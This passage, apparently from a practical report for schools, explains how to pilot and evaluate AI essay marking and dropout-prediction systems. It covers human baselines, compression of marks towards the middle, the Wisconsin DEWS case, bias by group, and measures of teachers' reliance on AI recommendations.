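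The pilot therefore needs a baseline from two teachers. The school has to measure it on the same scripts that the system marks, because another year's essays may be easier to mark or have a different spread. Joanna Williamson notes in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper that Ofqual published in January 2026, that the case for the system can often be no stronger than the evidence for the human marking. Matching the teachers' marks proves little if nobody can show that those marks are sound.

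A system that matches the human baseline isn't necessarily equivalent to a second teacher. Williamson cites a warning from ETS, an American testing organisation, that disagreements between two people mostly reflect individual quirks, while a system may also differ from people systematically. When different examiners mark the ten questions on a paper, their quirks partly cancel out. But if a system takes a mark off every answer with weak spelling, a pupil who spells poorly throughout loses ten marks.

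### Building a reference judgement

The school needs a reference judgement to find out whether the teacher or the system is closer to the right mark. The usual method is blind double marking, followed by adjudication where the two marks differ widely.

1. Draw scripts at random from the pilot's sample, including scripts on which the teacher and the system agreed.
2. Remove the names, the teacher's marks and comments, and everything the system produced.
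3. Ask two experienced markers who do not teach these pupils to practise on the same few scripts, then mark the rest separately.
4. If their marks are within a tolerance set beforehand, say two marks out of 30, take the average.
5. If the gap is larger, a senior marker marks the script before seeing the other two marks, then settles the reference mark and writes down the reason.

The team keeps the two original marks, which also provide the human–human baseline. It then uses the same measures to compare the system's mark and the mark of the single teacher who marked the essay in the ordinary way with the reference mark. That teacher cannot be one of the two reference markers, because the teacher's mark would then be compared partly with itself.

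Double marking is slow, and sending the panel only the essays on which the teacher and the system disagree saves time but misses the errors they share. In the invented example of 100 pass-or-fail essays in the first section, they disagreed on 30, and the panel sided with the teacher on 18 and the system on 12. If the team assumes that the other 70 are correct, the teacher is right on 88 essays and the system on 82. If the panel also marked those 70 and rejected the shared judgement on five, the teacher would be right on 83 and the system on 77. Five pupils would then have a wrong result that measuring agreement could not reveal. The panel needs to mark only a random sample of the agreed essays to estimate how common such errors are.

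Teachers and the system are quite likely to make some of the same errors. Both may reward fluent prose with little content, and a system trained on teachers' marks can pick up their habits. The panel may have the same habits if all its members come from one department, so at least one member should come from another school.

Some essays have no single right mark. If two good markers still differ by four marks after discussing a script, a single adjudicated mark gives a false impression of precision. The team can also report how often the system's mark fell within the range of the experts' marks.

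### Marks pulled towards the middle

Two British studies published in 2026 used real essays and found the same fault as in the five-essay example. The larger study, *AI in University Assessment* (Talmi, Corsi and colleagues, 2026), used 761 psychology essays volunteered by 125 students at three universities. The students had submitted them for formal assessment between 2022 and 2025. The researchers compared the official marks with those from three AI models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash.

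For each model, the team wrote 27 versions of the instructions. These varied in how much of the marking rubric they included, whether they gave the expected spread of marks or a warning against bunching them, and what kind of reasoning they required. The team used 153 of the 761 essays to choose the best version for each model, then used that version on all 761. The final results are based on a weighted average of the three models' marks. They may be slightly too favourable because they include the 153 essays used to choose the instructions.

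| University | Essays | Same degree band | Average size of gap, out of 100 | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

Most British degree bands are ten marks wide, with a First starting at 70, so a gap of five marks is half a band. Cambridge and Nottingham have the same average gap but very different QWKs, which can happen when one set of marks is more spread out or contains a few very large gaps. Talmi and colleagues consider the Cambridge figure close to what they would expect from two human markers, but they give no figure for two people marking these essays.

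Every model marked the best essays too low and the weakest too high. Essays that people had marked at 75 came out several points lower on average, and those marked at 50 came out several points higher. The spread of the models' marks ranged from 47% of the human spread (Gemini at Cambridge) to 82% (Claude at Nottingham). Even the best instructions did not remove the effect.

Adding more models did not help either, because their marks all tended to differ from the human marks in the same direction. Agreement (QWK) between any two models was above 0.74, higher than the agreement between their combined marks and the human marks at any of the three universities. If a school uses three AI systems as its panel of experts, it may get a reference judgement that seems reliable because the systems agree, but is wrong.

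The smaller study, *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026), tested ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant on 50 first-year bioscience essays of about 1,500 words. The researchers chose the essays from a pool of 450 to cover a wide range of marks. A single academic had marked each essay on seven criteria, and the models used the same criteria under four conditions. In the first, the model received only the rubric and the essay. In the second, it marked the essays one after another in the same chat. In the other two, it also received human marks, either alone or with the markers' feedback.

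The models' averages looked tolerably close to the human average of 66.1, ranging from 3.6 marks below it to 7.3 above. Both extremes came from GPT-5.1. Its average was lowest when it received only the rubric and the essay, and highest when it marked the essays in one chat. A pilot team that overlooks how the chat is set up could therefore shift its average by almost 11 marks.

The AI's overall marks for individual essays ranged from 24 below the human mark to 21 above. On one criterion, organisation, they ranged from 37 below to 40 above. According to the statistical model that Kay and colleagues fitted, the AI would give about 66 to an essay that a person marked at 50 and about 67 to one marked at 80, so the 30-mark difference would almost disappear. Giving the AI models human marks and feedback brought only modest and inconsistent improvement.

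Part of this pull towards the middle would appear with any second marker. An essay that one person marks at 80 is more likely than most to have been marked generously, so a colleague will tend to mark it lower. If two human markers' marks had the same spread and correlated at 0.6 (an assumption, not a finding of the study), the second would give an average of about 74 to essays the first marked at 80, and about 56 to those the first marked at 50. The models' 67 and 66 are much closer together than that, but the fault is smaller than a comparison with one marker suggests. Kay and colleagues recommend using a consensus of several human markers in future.

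Five models from three companies showed the same tendency in these studies. Newer models may do better, and neither study involved school pupils, so a school should treat these results as a reason to check its own system, which it can do by plotting the gaps between the system's marks and a human marker's. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (Olivos, Kamelski and Ascui-Gac, 2025) compared human marks with those of two GPT-4o models on 70 handwritten exams. It used a Bland–Altman plot, which shows the gap between two marks against their average. Using the average instead of the first marker's score removes most of the effect of a generous first mark. Two lines on the plot mark the range in which 95% of the gaps should fall, and the paper suggests looking again at exams outside it. The department should make the same plot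 for its two human markers, to see how much of the pattern is peculiar to the system.

If a system's only fault is that its marks span too narrow a range, the school can rescale them. This would work almost perfectly on the five invented essays, because the system ranked them correctly. It would work much less well on the psychology essays, where the correlation between the human and AI rank orders was between 0.36 and 0.65, because widening the range also enlarges the errors. After rescaling, the team has to test the system on new scripts.

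### Cut scores and groups of pupils

An error of two marks can change a student's result near a cut score but is harmless in the middle of a grade. Suppose the pass mark is 12 out of 30 and the department has reference judgements for 200 essays, 40 of which are within two marks of the pass mark. The system puts 26 of these 40 on the correct side of the pass mark, and 158 of the other 160. Its overall accuracy is 92%, but its accuracy is only 65% on the essays near the pass mark, where a second opinion would be most useful. The teacher's judgements need the same check, since a teacher who gets 25 of the 40 right is no more accurate than the system on those essays.

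The team should count wrong passes and wrong fails separately. A system that pulls marks towards the middle will tend to pass weak pupils who should fail and deny top grades to strong ones. In the psychology study, the AI gave higher marks than humans to weaker work and lower marks to stronger work, with the crossover somewhere between the upper 50s and the low 60s. The pull was therefore weak around the boundary at 60 and stronger at 70, where Firsts begin.

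The simplest way to check groups of pupils, such as those still learning English or those with special educational needs, is to calculate the mean signed difference for each group. But this figure can be misleading if the system squeezes the scale. Suppose a system adds three marks to every essay worth 10, takes three from every essay worth 24, and takes one more mark from pupils still learning English because of their grammar. If most of those pupils write essays worth 10, they gain about two marks on average, and the system seems to favour them. Yet they get one mark less than other pupils whose essays are also worth 10. The team therefore also has to compare pupils with similar reference marks.

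Williamson describes a 2024 study by Johnson and Zhang that made both kinds of comparison, adjusting the second for an estimate of each writer's true score. They had GPT-4o mark essays without giving it any marked examples and found differences between racial and ethnic groups, but could not determine which features of the essays caused them. The psychology study suggests some possible causes, because its AI marks rose with essay length, sentence complexity and range of vocabulary, while its human marks had almost no relationship with these features. The effects were small, but pupils still learning English may well write shorter and simpler sentences than classmates who understand the subject equally well.

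This kind of comparison cannot detect a prejudice that the reference markers share with the system. Removing names helps, though a pupil's dialect or handwriting may still reveal something about them. A comparison also provides little evidence about a group of 12 pupils, for the reasons given in the section on setting up the pilot.

### The thresholds of 2012

For years, testing organisations judged automated scoring against thresholds from *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012). (This is David Williamson, not the author of the Ofqual paper.) The quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) between the system and a human marker had to be at least 0.70, and no more than 0.10 below the QWK between two human markers. The average difference between the system's marks and the human marks could not exceed 0.15 of a standard deviation overall, or 0.10 for any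 group of test takers.

The framework was mainly for systems that mark alongside a person, with stricter criteria suggested for a system that marks alone. The measures are still used for school tests. A 2024 study of hybrid scoring by the Texas Education Agency, for example, includes both exact agreement and QWK.

The thresholds have gaps when used as a pass mark for a school's pilot. None of the three universities' figures in the psychology study reaches 0.70, but two competent people marking essays may not reach it either. The five invented essays have a QWK of 0.84 and an average difference of zero, so they meet both of the overall limits that do not depend on a second human marker. The threshold relative to human markers is the most useful because it adjusts for how difficult the essays are to mark. Williamson notes that ETS now rejects a single threshold for general use in its guidance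 and expects testers to justify one for each assessment and use.

### Why agreement does not establish validity

A mark is valid if it measures what the assessment is supposed to measure. In the Ofqual paper, Williamson argues that no level of agreement with human marks is enough on its own to show that a mark is valid.

The evidence a school needs depends on what it claims for the system. It might claim that the system predicts the mark a person would give, complements people by judging some things better and others worse, replicates human marking with all its faults, or improves on human marking. Agreement with human marks can, on its own, support only the first claim, because a method can predict marks without measuring the quality of the work. If the best writers in a year group also write the most, a program that counts words will agree fairly well with their teachers, but it will give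 too low a mark to a pupil who makes a brilliant argument in a page and a half.

Williamson cites research which found that the reasons an AI system gives for its marks may not reflect how it reached them, and may even rationalise a mark based on a biased feature. A sensible paragraph about a pupil's use of evidence therefore doesn't show that the evidence affected the mark.

Checking how the system's marks change when essays are altered is a better test. Williamson reports work by Lottridge and colleagues in which scoring engines built on language models gave undeserved marks to essays with shuffled words, off-topic essays and nonsense in complex language. A department can make three altered copies of each of 20 old essays. In the first it deletes the second half, which should lower the mark a lot. In the second it repeats a paragraph, which should not raise the mark. In the third it corrects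 only the spelling, which should change the mark by no more than the mark scheme allows for spelling. If the mark barely changes when half the essay is missing, agreement with human markers on complete essays is weak evidence that the system marks well.

The evidence also has to come from the setting where the school will use the system. A system that marks *Macbeth* essays well may mark poetry badly, and exam boards rarely reuse their questions, so good results on last year's paper may not carry over to this year's. Williamson concludes that the current evidence doesn't support a general case for AI marking in high-stakes qualifications, and that each qualification needs evidence about its own pupils and types of question. A system whose marks only trigger a second look by a person needs less evidence than one whose marks count directly.

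Even very good evidence from a silent phase does not show how well the system will agree with teachers once pupils know about it, because the pupils wrote those essays for a teacher. Pupils who know that a machine will assess their work may start to write what it scores highly, such as longer essays with more elaborate vocabulary. Agreement with teachers could then fall even though the system has not changed, so the department would have to repeat the comparison on essays written after pupils found out.

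## Testing predictions about pupils against later outcomes

A pilot can check a dropout prediction against what later happens to the pupil, although the outcome itself can mislead.

### Storing the prediction and waiting

The operator runs the system on a set date and stores the scores where staff cannot see them. When the waiting period ends, the analyst looks up what happened to each pupil and compares it with the stored score.

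The team has to define the outcome before the pilot starts. If the outcome is dropping out, for example, a pupil who moves to a college in the next town has left the school but has not dropped out. If the school cannot trace a pupil, the analyst should record the outcome as unknown and report the number of such pupils. Counting them all as successes would make a system that had rated them unlikely to drop out look more accurate than it is, and untraced pupils probably differ from the rest.

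If an outcome takes several years to observe, the system being tested may no longer exist by then. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated a dropout prediction system for which the state trained new models every year. The 2020–21 model for 8th grade (ages 13 to 14) was trained on data from pupils who had been in that grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, the most recent pupils whose outcomes the state knew. Most schools will do better to test predictions of distant outcomes on past data and use the silent phase to test predictions of nearer ones, such as whether a pupil is still enrolled the following autumn.

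### Measures for a rare outcome

Suppose a group of schools stores predictions for 1,000 pupils, and 50 of them leave early.

| | Left early | Stayed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flagged the pupil | 30 | 80 | 110 |
| System did not flag the pupil | 20 | 870 | 890 |

The table gives three of the measures the team needs, and the fourth requires the scores themselves.

- Precision is the share of flagged pupils who did leave, 30 ÷ 110, or 27%.
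- The false alarm rate is the share of pupils who stayed but whom the system had flagged, 80 ÷ 950, or 8%.
- Missed cases are the pupils who left without a flag, 20 of the 50, or 40%.
- Calibration is the match between the predicted risks and what happened. If the system gave the 110 flagged pupils an average risk of 60%, about 66 of them should have left. Only 30 did, so the scores are far too high, even if they put the pupils in a sensible order.

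Overall accuracy is almost useless here. The system's predictions were correct for 900 pupils, or 90%. Predicting that every pupil would stay would have been correct for 95%, but would have identified none of those who left.

The 8% false alarm rate and the 27% precision describe the same 80 pupils, although the first sounds good and the second sounds terrible. Some people also use "false alarm rate" for the share of flagged pupils who stayed, which is 73% in this example. Anyone reading a supplier's figures should check what the supplier divided by.

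Precision also depends on how common the outcome is. In a district where 200 of 1,000 pupils drop out, a system with the same false alarm rate and the same share of missed cases would flag about 187 pupils, 120 of them correctly. Its precision would be 64%, even though the system itself had not improved. A school with few dropouts can therefore learn very little from a supplier's precision figure for a district with many.

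The number of pupils who leave also limits how precisely a pilot can measure the share of leavers the AI misses. With 50 leavers, the 40% miss rate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, however many pupils stayed.

### When help changes the outcome

Suppose a system flags 50 pupils, of whom 20 would leave without help. Staff see the list and give each of the 50 a mentor, and 10 of the 20 stay as a result. Precision falls from 40% to 20%, so effective help makes the predictions look less accurate. Perdomo and colleagues write that a high-risk prediction should be a "self-negating" prophecy. A prediction of a poor outcome can also come true because the label discourages the pupil or lowers a teacher's expectations.

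A silent phase removes both effects because staff never see the score. They can still respond to what they notice about a pupil themselves. For example, a form tutor who notices three weeks of absence will ring home, whether or not a computer has counted the same absences. The pilot therefore tests predictions of which pupils will leave despite the school's usual help, rather than without any help.

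A system trained on past records predicts how pupils will do with the help such pupils have usually had. This is often what the school wants to know, since it would offer new help on top of the old. But it is dangerous to use low risk scores to take help away. If pupils with poor attendance have always had a mentor and mostly stayed in school, the system may rate such pupils as unlikely to leave. They may become more likely to leave once the mentor goes to someone else.

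Leaving out the pupils whom staff helped doesn't solve the problem, because they are probably the ones who worried staff most, and the remaining pupils may be easier to predict.

### Outcomes known only for selected pupils

For some predictions, the school learns the outcome only if staff choose to look. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

In a hypothetical pilot, a system predicts which of 200 pupils have an unrecognised learning difficulty. Teachers refer 40 pupils for assessment without seeing the system's output, and the assessor confirms a difficulty in 28. The system flags 50 pupils, including 25 whom the teachers referred. The assessor confirms a difficulty in 20 of those 25. Nobody assesses the other 25 flagged pupils.

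Precision is 20 ÷ 50, or 40%, if the school treats those 25 as false alarms, and 20 ÷ 25, or 80%, if it leaves them out. The true figure could be anywhere from 40%, if none of the 25 has a difficulty, to 90%, if they all do. The 80% figure is probably too high, since teachers had their own reasons to worry about the pupils they referred.

The number of missed cases is just as uncertain. The system failed to flag eight pupils whose difficulty the assessor confirmed, and it may have missed others among the 135 pupils whom neither it nor the teachers picked out.

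Hiding the system's recommendations from teachers does not solve this problem, because teachers' ordinary choices still decide who gets assessed. The school can correct for this by also assessing some pupils whom teachers did not refer. It can draw one random sample from the 25 and another from the 135, and send both to an assessor who does not know which pupils the system flagged. These assessments can lead to real support, so the protocol and the letter to families have to mention them. If the school can't afford the assessments, it should publish the range of 40% to 90% instead of a single figure.

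### Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System

About 6,000 pupils a year drop out of Wisconsin's public schools, mostly in the last two grades, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)*. The department wanted to identify likely dropouts in the middle grades, while there was still time to help. Its analyst Jared Knowles built a system to do this using data that schools already had to report. *Of Needles and Haystacks* (Knowles, 2015) notes that earlier warning systems had often struck a poor balance between catching likely dropouts and avoiding false alarms.

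DEWS gave each pupil a score from 0 to 100 for the chance of graduating within four years of entering high school. A pupil who needed five years therefore counted the same as one who never finished. The system added a margin of error, usually about three points, to each score and labelled the pupil high-risk if the total was still below 78.5.

REL Midwest's *Making Connections* (2015), a set of slides from a federally funded research centre, includes the pilot's timetable. The department chose 34 schools in early 2013. In mid-April it sent the schools reports on all their 7th graders and a guide to reading the reports, and followed up with a survey. The statewide dashboard opened that September. By 2015 the system covered 225,000 pupils in about 1,000 schools.

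Schools received the scores at once and could act on them, so this was not a shadow pilot. It could show whether staff understood the reports, but nobody could check the predictions yet because the pilot's 7th graders were not due to graduate until 2018. The evidence on accuracy at that stage came from past data. Perdomo and colleagues report that the AUC, the chance of ranking a random pair of pupils correctly, was 0.86 in the early work and 0.80 for the 8th graders who later received scores.

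Those pupils, about 215,000 in four year groups, make up the main evaluation. Nearly 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and just under 70% of those labelled high-risk. The system sorted pupils usefully, since high-risk pupils were about ten times as likely as low-risk pupils not to graduate on time. But most high-risk pupils did graduate on time. These rounded figures also imply that more than a third of the pupils who did not graduate on time were in the low-risk group, because it was so large (about 83% of all pupils).

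### Whether the label helped

The evaluation also tested whether labelling pupils high-risk improved their results, as it should if schools act on the label. Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity, which compares pupils just above and below a cutoff. A pupil with an adjusted score of 78.4 was labelled high-risk and one with 78.6 was labelled moderate-risk, although the two were almost identical in other ways. A jump in graduation rates at the cutoff would therefore be an effect of the label and any help that came with it.

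In districts that had looked at the scores, the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points among the 1,888 pupils within a point of the cutoff. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.0 to 11.6, so the label may have helped substantially, had no effect, or done slight harm. When the researchers doubled the width of the band around the cutoff, the estimate halved to 2.4 points. Being labelled moderate rather than low risk raised graduation by an estimated 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1.

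An effect of 5 points would be worth having, since it is about the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. But eight years of scores across the whole state did not settle whether the effect was real, which suggests that a single school could learn little about it. The design also compares one label with another, not with having no system, and applies only to pupils near the line between the two labels.

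Randomised trials of similar systems are not much more encouraging. One assigned 37 of 73 schools in the Midwest to a warning system that came with a procedure for choosing and monitoring help for pupils. THE Journal's *Study* (2017) reports that the system reduced both chronic absence and course failure, but Perdomo and colleagues say the same trial found only a small fall in chronic absence. In a review chapter for the OECD, Bowers cites another trial that found no significant difference in course failures or credits earned.

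### Why individual scores added little

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed a score for each pupil. They trained one model on all the data, including each pupil's test results, absences and suspensions. They trained another only on school and district data, such as average test scores, spending and local income, so it gave classmates the same score. They tested both on about 40,000 pupils whose records they had not used in training.

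Of the 11% of pupils whom the full model put at greatest risk, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of the 11% whom the school-level model picked. The full model was better, but Perdomo and colleagues argue that the difference hardly matters for deciding whom to help. If tutoring adds 5 percentage points to a pupil's chance of graduating, helping either group would produce the same number of extra graduates, because both groups' graduation rates are far below 95% and can rise by the full 5 points.

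The argument depends on help working equally well for both groups. Of every 100 pupils on the full model's list, 39 will not graduate on time, compared with 32 on the other list. Individual scores are therefore worth having if help works only for pupils in the deepest trouble, but the school-level list could be better if help works best for pupils who are nearly on course. Perdomo and colleagues found no sign that the effect of the label differed between groups of pupils, but their samples were too small to rule out a difference.

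School-level targeting also overlooks struggling pupils in successful districts. It works in Wisconsin because the state's districts are so unequal that five of more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of all dropouts. The researchers warn against assuming the same in a place like New York City. School-level targeting is a good way for a state to decide where to send money, but a head teacher can't use it to choose among pupils in one school, because they would all have the same score.

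### False alarms by race

The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* reported that DEWS was wrong nearly three quarters of the time when it predicted that a pupil would not graduate on time. It was wrong significantly more often about Black and Hispanic pupils than about White pupils, and the state had known since 2021 that the system's predictions were unfair. Many staff did not know that it used race and eligibility for free or cheaper school lunches to make predictions. Pupils told The Markup that the high-risk label was stigmatising.

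The system raised many false alarms partly because the department had set it to accept more of them, as Todd Feathers, who reported the story, explained in PBS Wisconsin's *Todd Feathers on the Wisconsin Dropout Early Warning System*. That choice is defensible if a false alarm leads to an unnecessary chat with a counsellor, but much less so if it stigmatises the pupil.

Perdomo and colleagues found a bias in the other direction. DEWS scores were too low for everyone, but especially for White pupils. Among pupils who actually had an 80% chance of graduating on time, White pupils had scores of about 35 and non-White pupils about 60. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would therefore help White pupils before non-White pupils who were equally at risk.

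Both findings can be true if The Markup's comparison counts wrong flags among pupils who went on to graduate. Suppose each of two groups has 1,000 pupils.

| | Did not graduate on time | Flagged | Flagged correctly | Precision | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 50 | 15 | 30% | 35 ÷ 950 = 4% |
| Group B | 250 | 300 | 120 | 40% | 180 ÷ 750 = 24% |

A flag is more reliable in group B, but a pupil in that group who goes on to graduate is about six times as likely to be wrongly flagged. A pilot has to report both figures for each group, along with calibration, because a system can look fair on one measure and unfair on another.

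The Markup also reported, based on the researchers' then-unpublished findings, that DEWS had no effect on graduation for high-risk pupils. The published evaluation is more cautious, because the interval of −2 to 12 points includes the possibility of a substantial benefit.

The department's spokesperson, Abigail Swetz, denied that the system was racist, telling The Markup, "It's math that reflects our systems." She said that the state needed such tools because its education system was systemically racist. After seeing the findings, she said that The Markup had fundamentally misunderstood how DEWS worked, but did not say what it had got wrong.

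The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023. It told districts that it was pausing the system to explore tools that met the current needs of staff and pupils, and did not mention accuracy or race. As of August 2026, the department's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* still carried the notice, with advice to use local data instead.

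### A simple rule and a plan for help

Before official use, the team should compare the system with a rule that staff could apply from a spreadsheet. Wisconsin's dashboard already included such rules. It rated a pupil's attendance as high risk after more than 20 days of absence in a year, behaviour after three days of suspension or expulsion, and mobility after more than one change of school.

Comparing the system with a simple count of absences is fair only if both methods flag the same number of pupils. In the example of 1,000 pupils, the system flagged 110, including 30 of the 50 who left. Suppose the 110 pupils with the most absences include 27 of the 50. The system would then have found three more, a difference that could easily be luck. The school has to decide whether that is worth the cost, the extra data and a score that nobody can explain to a parent.

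Staff judgement should be tested in the same way. On the day the system runs, before anyone sees a score, each form tutor can list the pupils they are worried about. *Delivery of State-provided Predictive Analytics to Schools* (Clune and Knowles, 2016) reports that in Wisconsin the state's list and the schools' own lists did not always match. The pupils who appear on only one list are the ones to follow, because their outcomes show whether the system or the tutors identified a risk that the other missed.

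The school also has to ask what would happen to a flagged pupil. Clune and Knowles, one of whom built DEWS, acknowledged that the link between its scores and actual help was not as strong as it could be. The superintendent of one Wisconsin district told The Markup that the state had handed over the data and left staff to work out what to do with it. In Racine, middle schools used the scores to choose pupils for a "Violence Free Zone" programme, which included sending disruptive pupils to a separate classroom, so a pupil flagged by mistake could miss ordinary lessons.

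The plan should therefore specify who contacts the pupil, what they can offer, and how many pupils they can take on. If the school has mentors for 30 pupils, the team should calculate precision and missed cases for the 30 highest-risk pupils instead of all 110, because the other 80 won't get a mentor.

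## Measuring acceptance once teachers see the recommendation

In the reveal phase, teachers judge each script before and after they see the system's recommendation. Comparing the two judgements shows how often teachers follow the system and whether they tend to follow it when it is right.

### The procedure

The English department could run the phase in five steps.

1. The teacher reads the essay and enters a mark, as in the silent phase.
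2. The form locks that mark.
3. The recommendation appears, on the same screen that teachers would have in official use.
4. The teacher enters a mark again, in an empty field, and gives a reason if it differs from the recommendation.
5. The locked mark stays the official one, whatever the teacher entered afterwards.

The field for the new mark has to start empty. Otherwise, a tired teacher who leaves it unchanged will be counted as accepting the recommendation if the field contains the system's mark, or as refusing it if the field contains the teacher's own.

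The team also has to decide when to show teachers the recommendations. If each one appears straight after the teacher marks the essay, the teacher still remembers the essay but soon learns the system's patterns. By the twentieth essay, a teacher who has noticed that long answers get higher recommended marks may be marking with that in mind, in which case the locked marks are no longer independent of the system. It is safer to have teachers mark a whole class set before they see any recommendations, although they will then need to reread some essays. In either case, the team should take its agreement figure from the silent phase.

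If a recommendation convinces a teacher that the locked mark is wrong, the senior teacher rechecks the script blind, as in the silent phase.

### Why the teacher judges first

Most live products show the recommendation first, so nobody knows what the teacher would have decided alone. For this reason, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask participants for a decision before showing them the AI's advice. They take this method from research on how people use each other's advice.

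But judging first probably changes how teachers respond to the recommendation. They have to read the essay properly before they see the system's mark, and they may be reluctant to change a mark they have already given. Teachers may therefore over-trust the system less in the reveal phase than they would with a product that shows the recommendation first.

A school that plans to use such a product can test it on old scripts that have reference judgements. It randomly assigns teachers to mark with or without the recommendation on screen, then compares the two groups on the scripts that the system got wrong. If the teachers without recommendations are right on 50% of these scripts and the others on 20%, seeing the wrong recommendations lowered accuracy by about 30 percentage points. This difference estimates over-trust for the group, even though nobody knows what any one teacher would have decided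 without the recommendation. The school could instead keep the judge-first order in official use, but it would save little marking time.

### An example with 1,000 scripts

Suppose teachers judge 1,000 pass-or-fail scripts, a panel supplies the reference judgements, and teachers keep their first judgement whenever the system agrees with it.

| Before the reveal | Scripts | After the reveal |
|---|---|---|
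| Teacher and system both right | 720 | No change |
| Teacher and system both wrong | 80 | No change |
| Only the system right | 120 | Teachers switch in 90 and refuse in 30 |
| Only the teacher right | 80 | Teachers switch in 50 and refuse in 30 |

Four rates describe how the teachers responded.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Final judgements that match the recommendation ÷ all scripts | 940 ÷ 1,000 = 94% |
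| Switch rate | Switches ÷ scripts on which teacher and system first disagreed | 140 ÷ 200 = 70% |
| Correct switches | Switches to a right recommendation ÷ disagreements in which the system was right | 90 ÷ 120 = 75% |
| Correct refusals | Refusals of a wrong recommendation ÷ disagreements in which the teacher was right | 30 ÷ 80 = 37.5% |

Schemmer and colleagues call the rate of correct switches "relative AI reliance" and the rate of correct refusals "relative self-reliance". They leave out scripts on which the person and the AI already agreed, because an unchanged answer there does not show whether the person relied on the AI.

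The 94% acceptance rate is weak evidence of success because most of it comes from the 800 scripts on which teachers and the system agreed from the start. When a wrong recommendation contradicted a teacher's correct judgement, the teacher accepted the recommendation 62.5% of the time.

The teachers' accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, because they correct 90 mistakes and make 50 new ones. The system alone also scores 84%. The teachers refused 60 recommendations, keeping a right answer in 30 cases and a wrong one in the other 30, so their review did not improve on the system's accuracy overall.

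With the same 140 switches, accuracy could have ranged from 78%, if teachers had switched to all 80 wrong recommendations, to 90%, if they had switched to all 120 right ones. Switching at random in 70% of disagreements would have given an accuracy of about 83%, so the teachers' choices about when to switch produced only about 12 more correct results per 1,000 scripts than chance.

Differences in terminology can mislead anyone who compares these rates with published ones. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses "agreement fraction" for what this report calls acceptance, the share of decisions that match the system's after people have seen its advice. "Over-reliance" can also have a broader meaning than over-trust. A table in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) gives a traditional definition that counts every acceptance of wrong advice, even when the person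 had already made the same mistake alone. By that definition, the teachers over-relied on 130 of the system's 160 wrong recommendations. On 80 of those scripts, they had made the same mistake before they saw the recommendation, so only the other 50 count as over-trust.

Even with 1,000 scripts, the rate of correct refusals is based on only 80 of them, so its margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. A department with 180 essays would have about 14 such cases and a margin of about 25 points. These small numbers are one reason to add seeded errors, which are recommendations the team makes wrong on purpose. The next section covers them.

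### Refusing too much

Teachers can also trust a system too little. Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, see an AI's verdict, and answer again. Each person judged 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was wrong on half. When the AI gave no explanation, participants switched to its answer in only 30% of the cases where they had been wrong and it was right, but they kept 72% of the right answers that it contradicted. Their accuracy fell from 55.5% to about 54% after they saw the advice.

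Another group also saw which words had influenced the AI. Their rate of correct switches rose to 39%, while their rate of correct refusals stayed about the same, at 69%. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations improved people's overall use of AI advice by 2 to 4 percentage points but did not make them better at rejecting wrong advice, which they overrode 40% of the time without explanations and 38% with them.

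These results come from people paid a few cents an answer to judge hotel reviews, so they are a poor guide to how English teachers will respond when marking essays on *Macbeth*. Still, they are a good reason to report correct switches and correct refusals separately, since a change to the screen can improve one without affecting the other. They also show why the reveal phase should use the same explanations as the product, as teachers may respond differently to a mark alone than to a mark with a fluent paragraph of reasons.

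### Weight of advice for numerical marks

With marks out of 30, a teacher can also move part of the way. The teacher who gave the *Macbeth* essay 17 might see the system's 21 and settle on 20. Research on advice measures such a move with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (new mark − first mark) ÷ (recommended mark − first mark)

In this example, the weight is (20 − 17) ÷ (21 − 17), or 0.75, so the teacher moved three quarters of the way to the recommended mark. A weight of 0 means the teacher ignored the recommendation, and 1 means the teacher adopted it in full. If the teacher's first mark matches the recommendation, the formula divides by zero and gives no result. If the two differ by only one mark, a teacher who uses whole marks can't move only part of the way, so the team might count only essays with a gap of at least three marks.

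An average weight of 0.5 can mean that every teacher in a department moves halfway towards the system's mark, or that half of them always adopt it and the other half never do. The second pattern points to a training problem that is not visible in the average, so the team should look at each teacher's weights.

The weight also doesn't show whether the teacher moved to a better mark. If the reference mark for the *Macbeth* essay is 18, the teacher started one mark too low and ended two marks too high. The team therefore has to report the average distance between teachers' marks and the reference marks before and after the reveal.

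This matters most with systems that pull marks towards the middle. In the earlier example of five essays, the teacher's marks ran from 8 to 26 and the system's from 12 to 22. If the teacher gave every recommendation a weight of 0.5, the final marks would run from 10 to 24. No mark would move by more than two, which is easy to accept when looking at one essay at a time, but the gap between the best and worst essays would shrink from 18 marks to 14.

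### Why a low override rate proves little

Live products that never record a teacher's first judgement can't produce most of these figures. They can report an override rate, the share of the system's judgements that somebody changed. In the 1,000-script example that rate would be 6%, which sounds reassuring even though teachers had given up 50 correct judgements.

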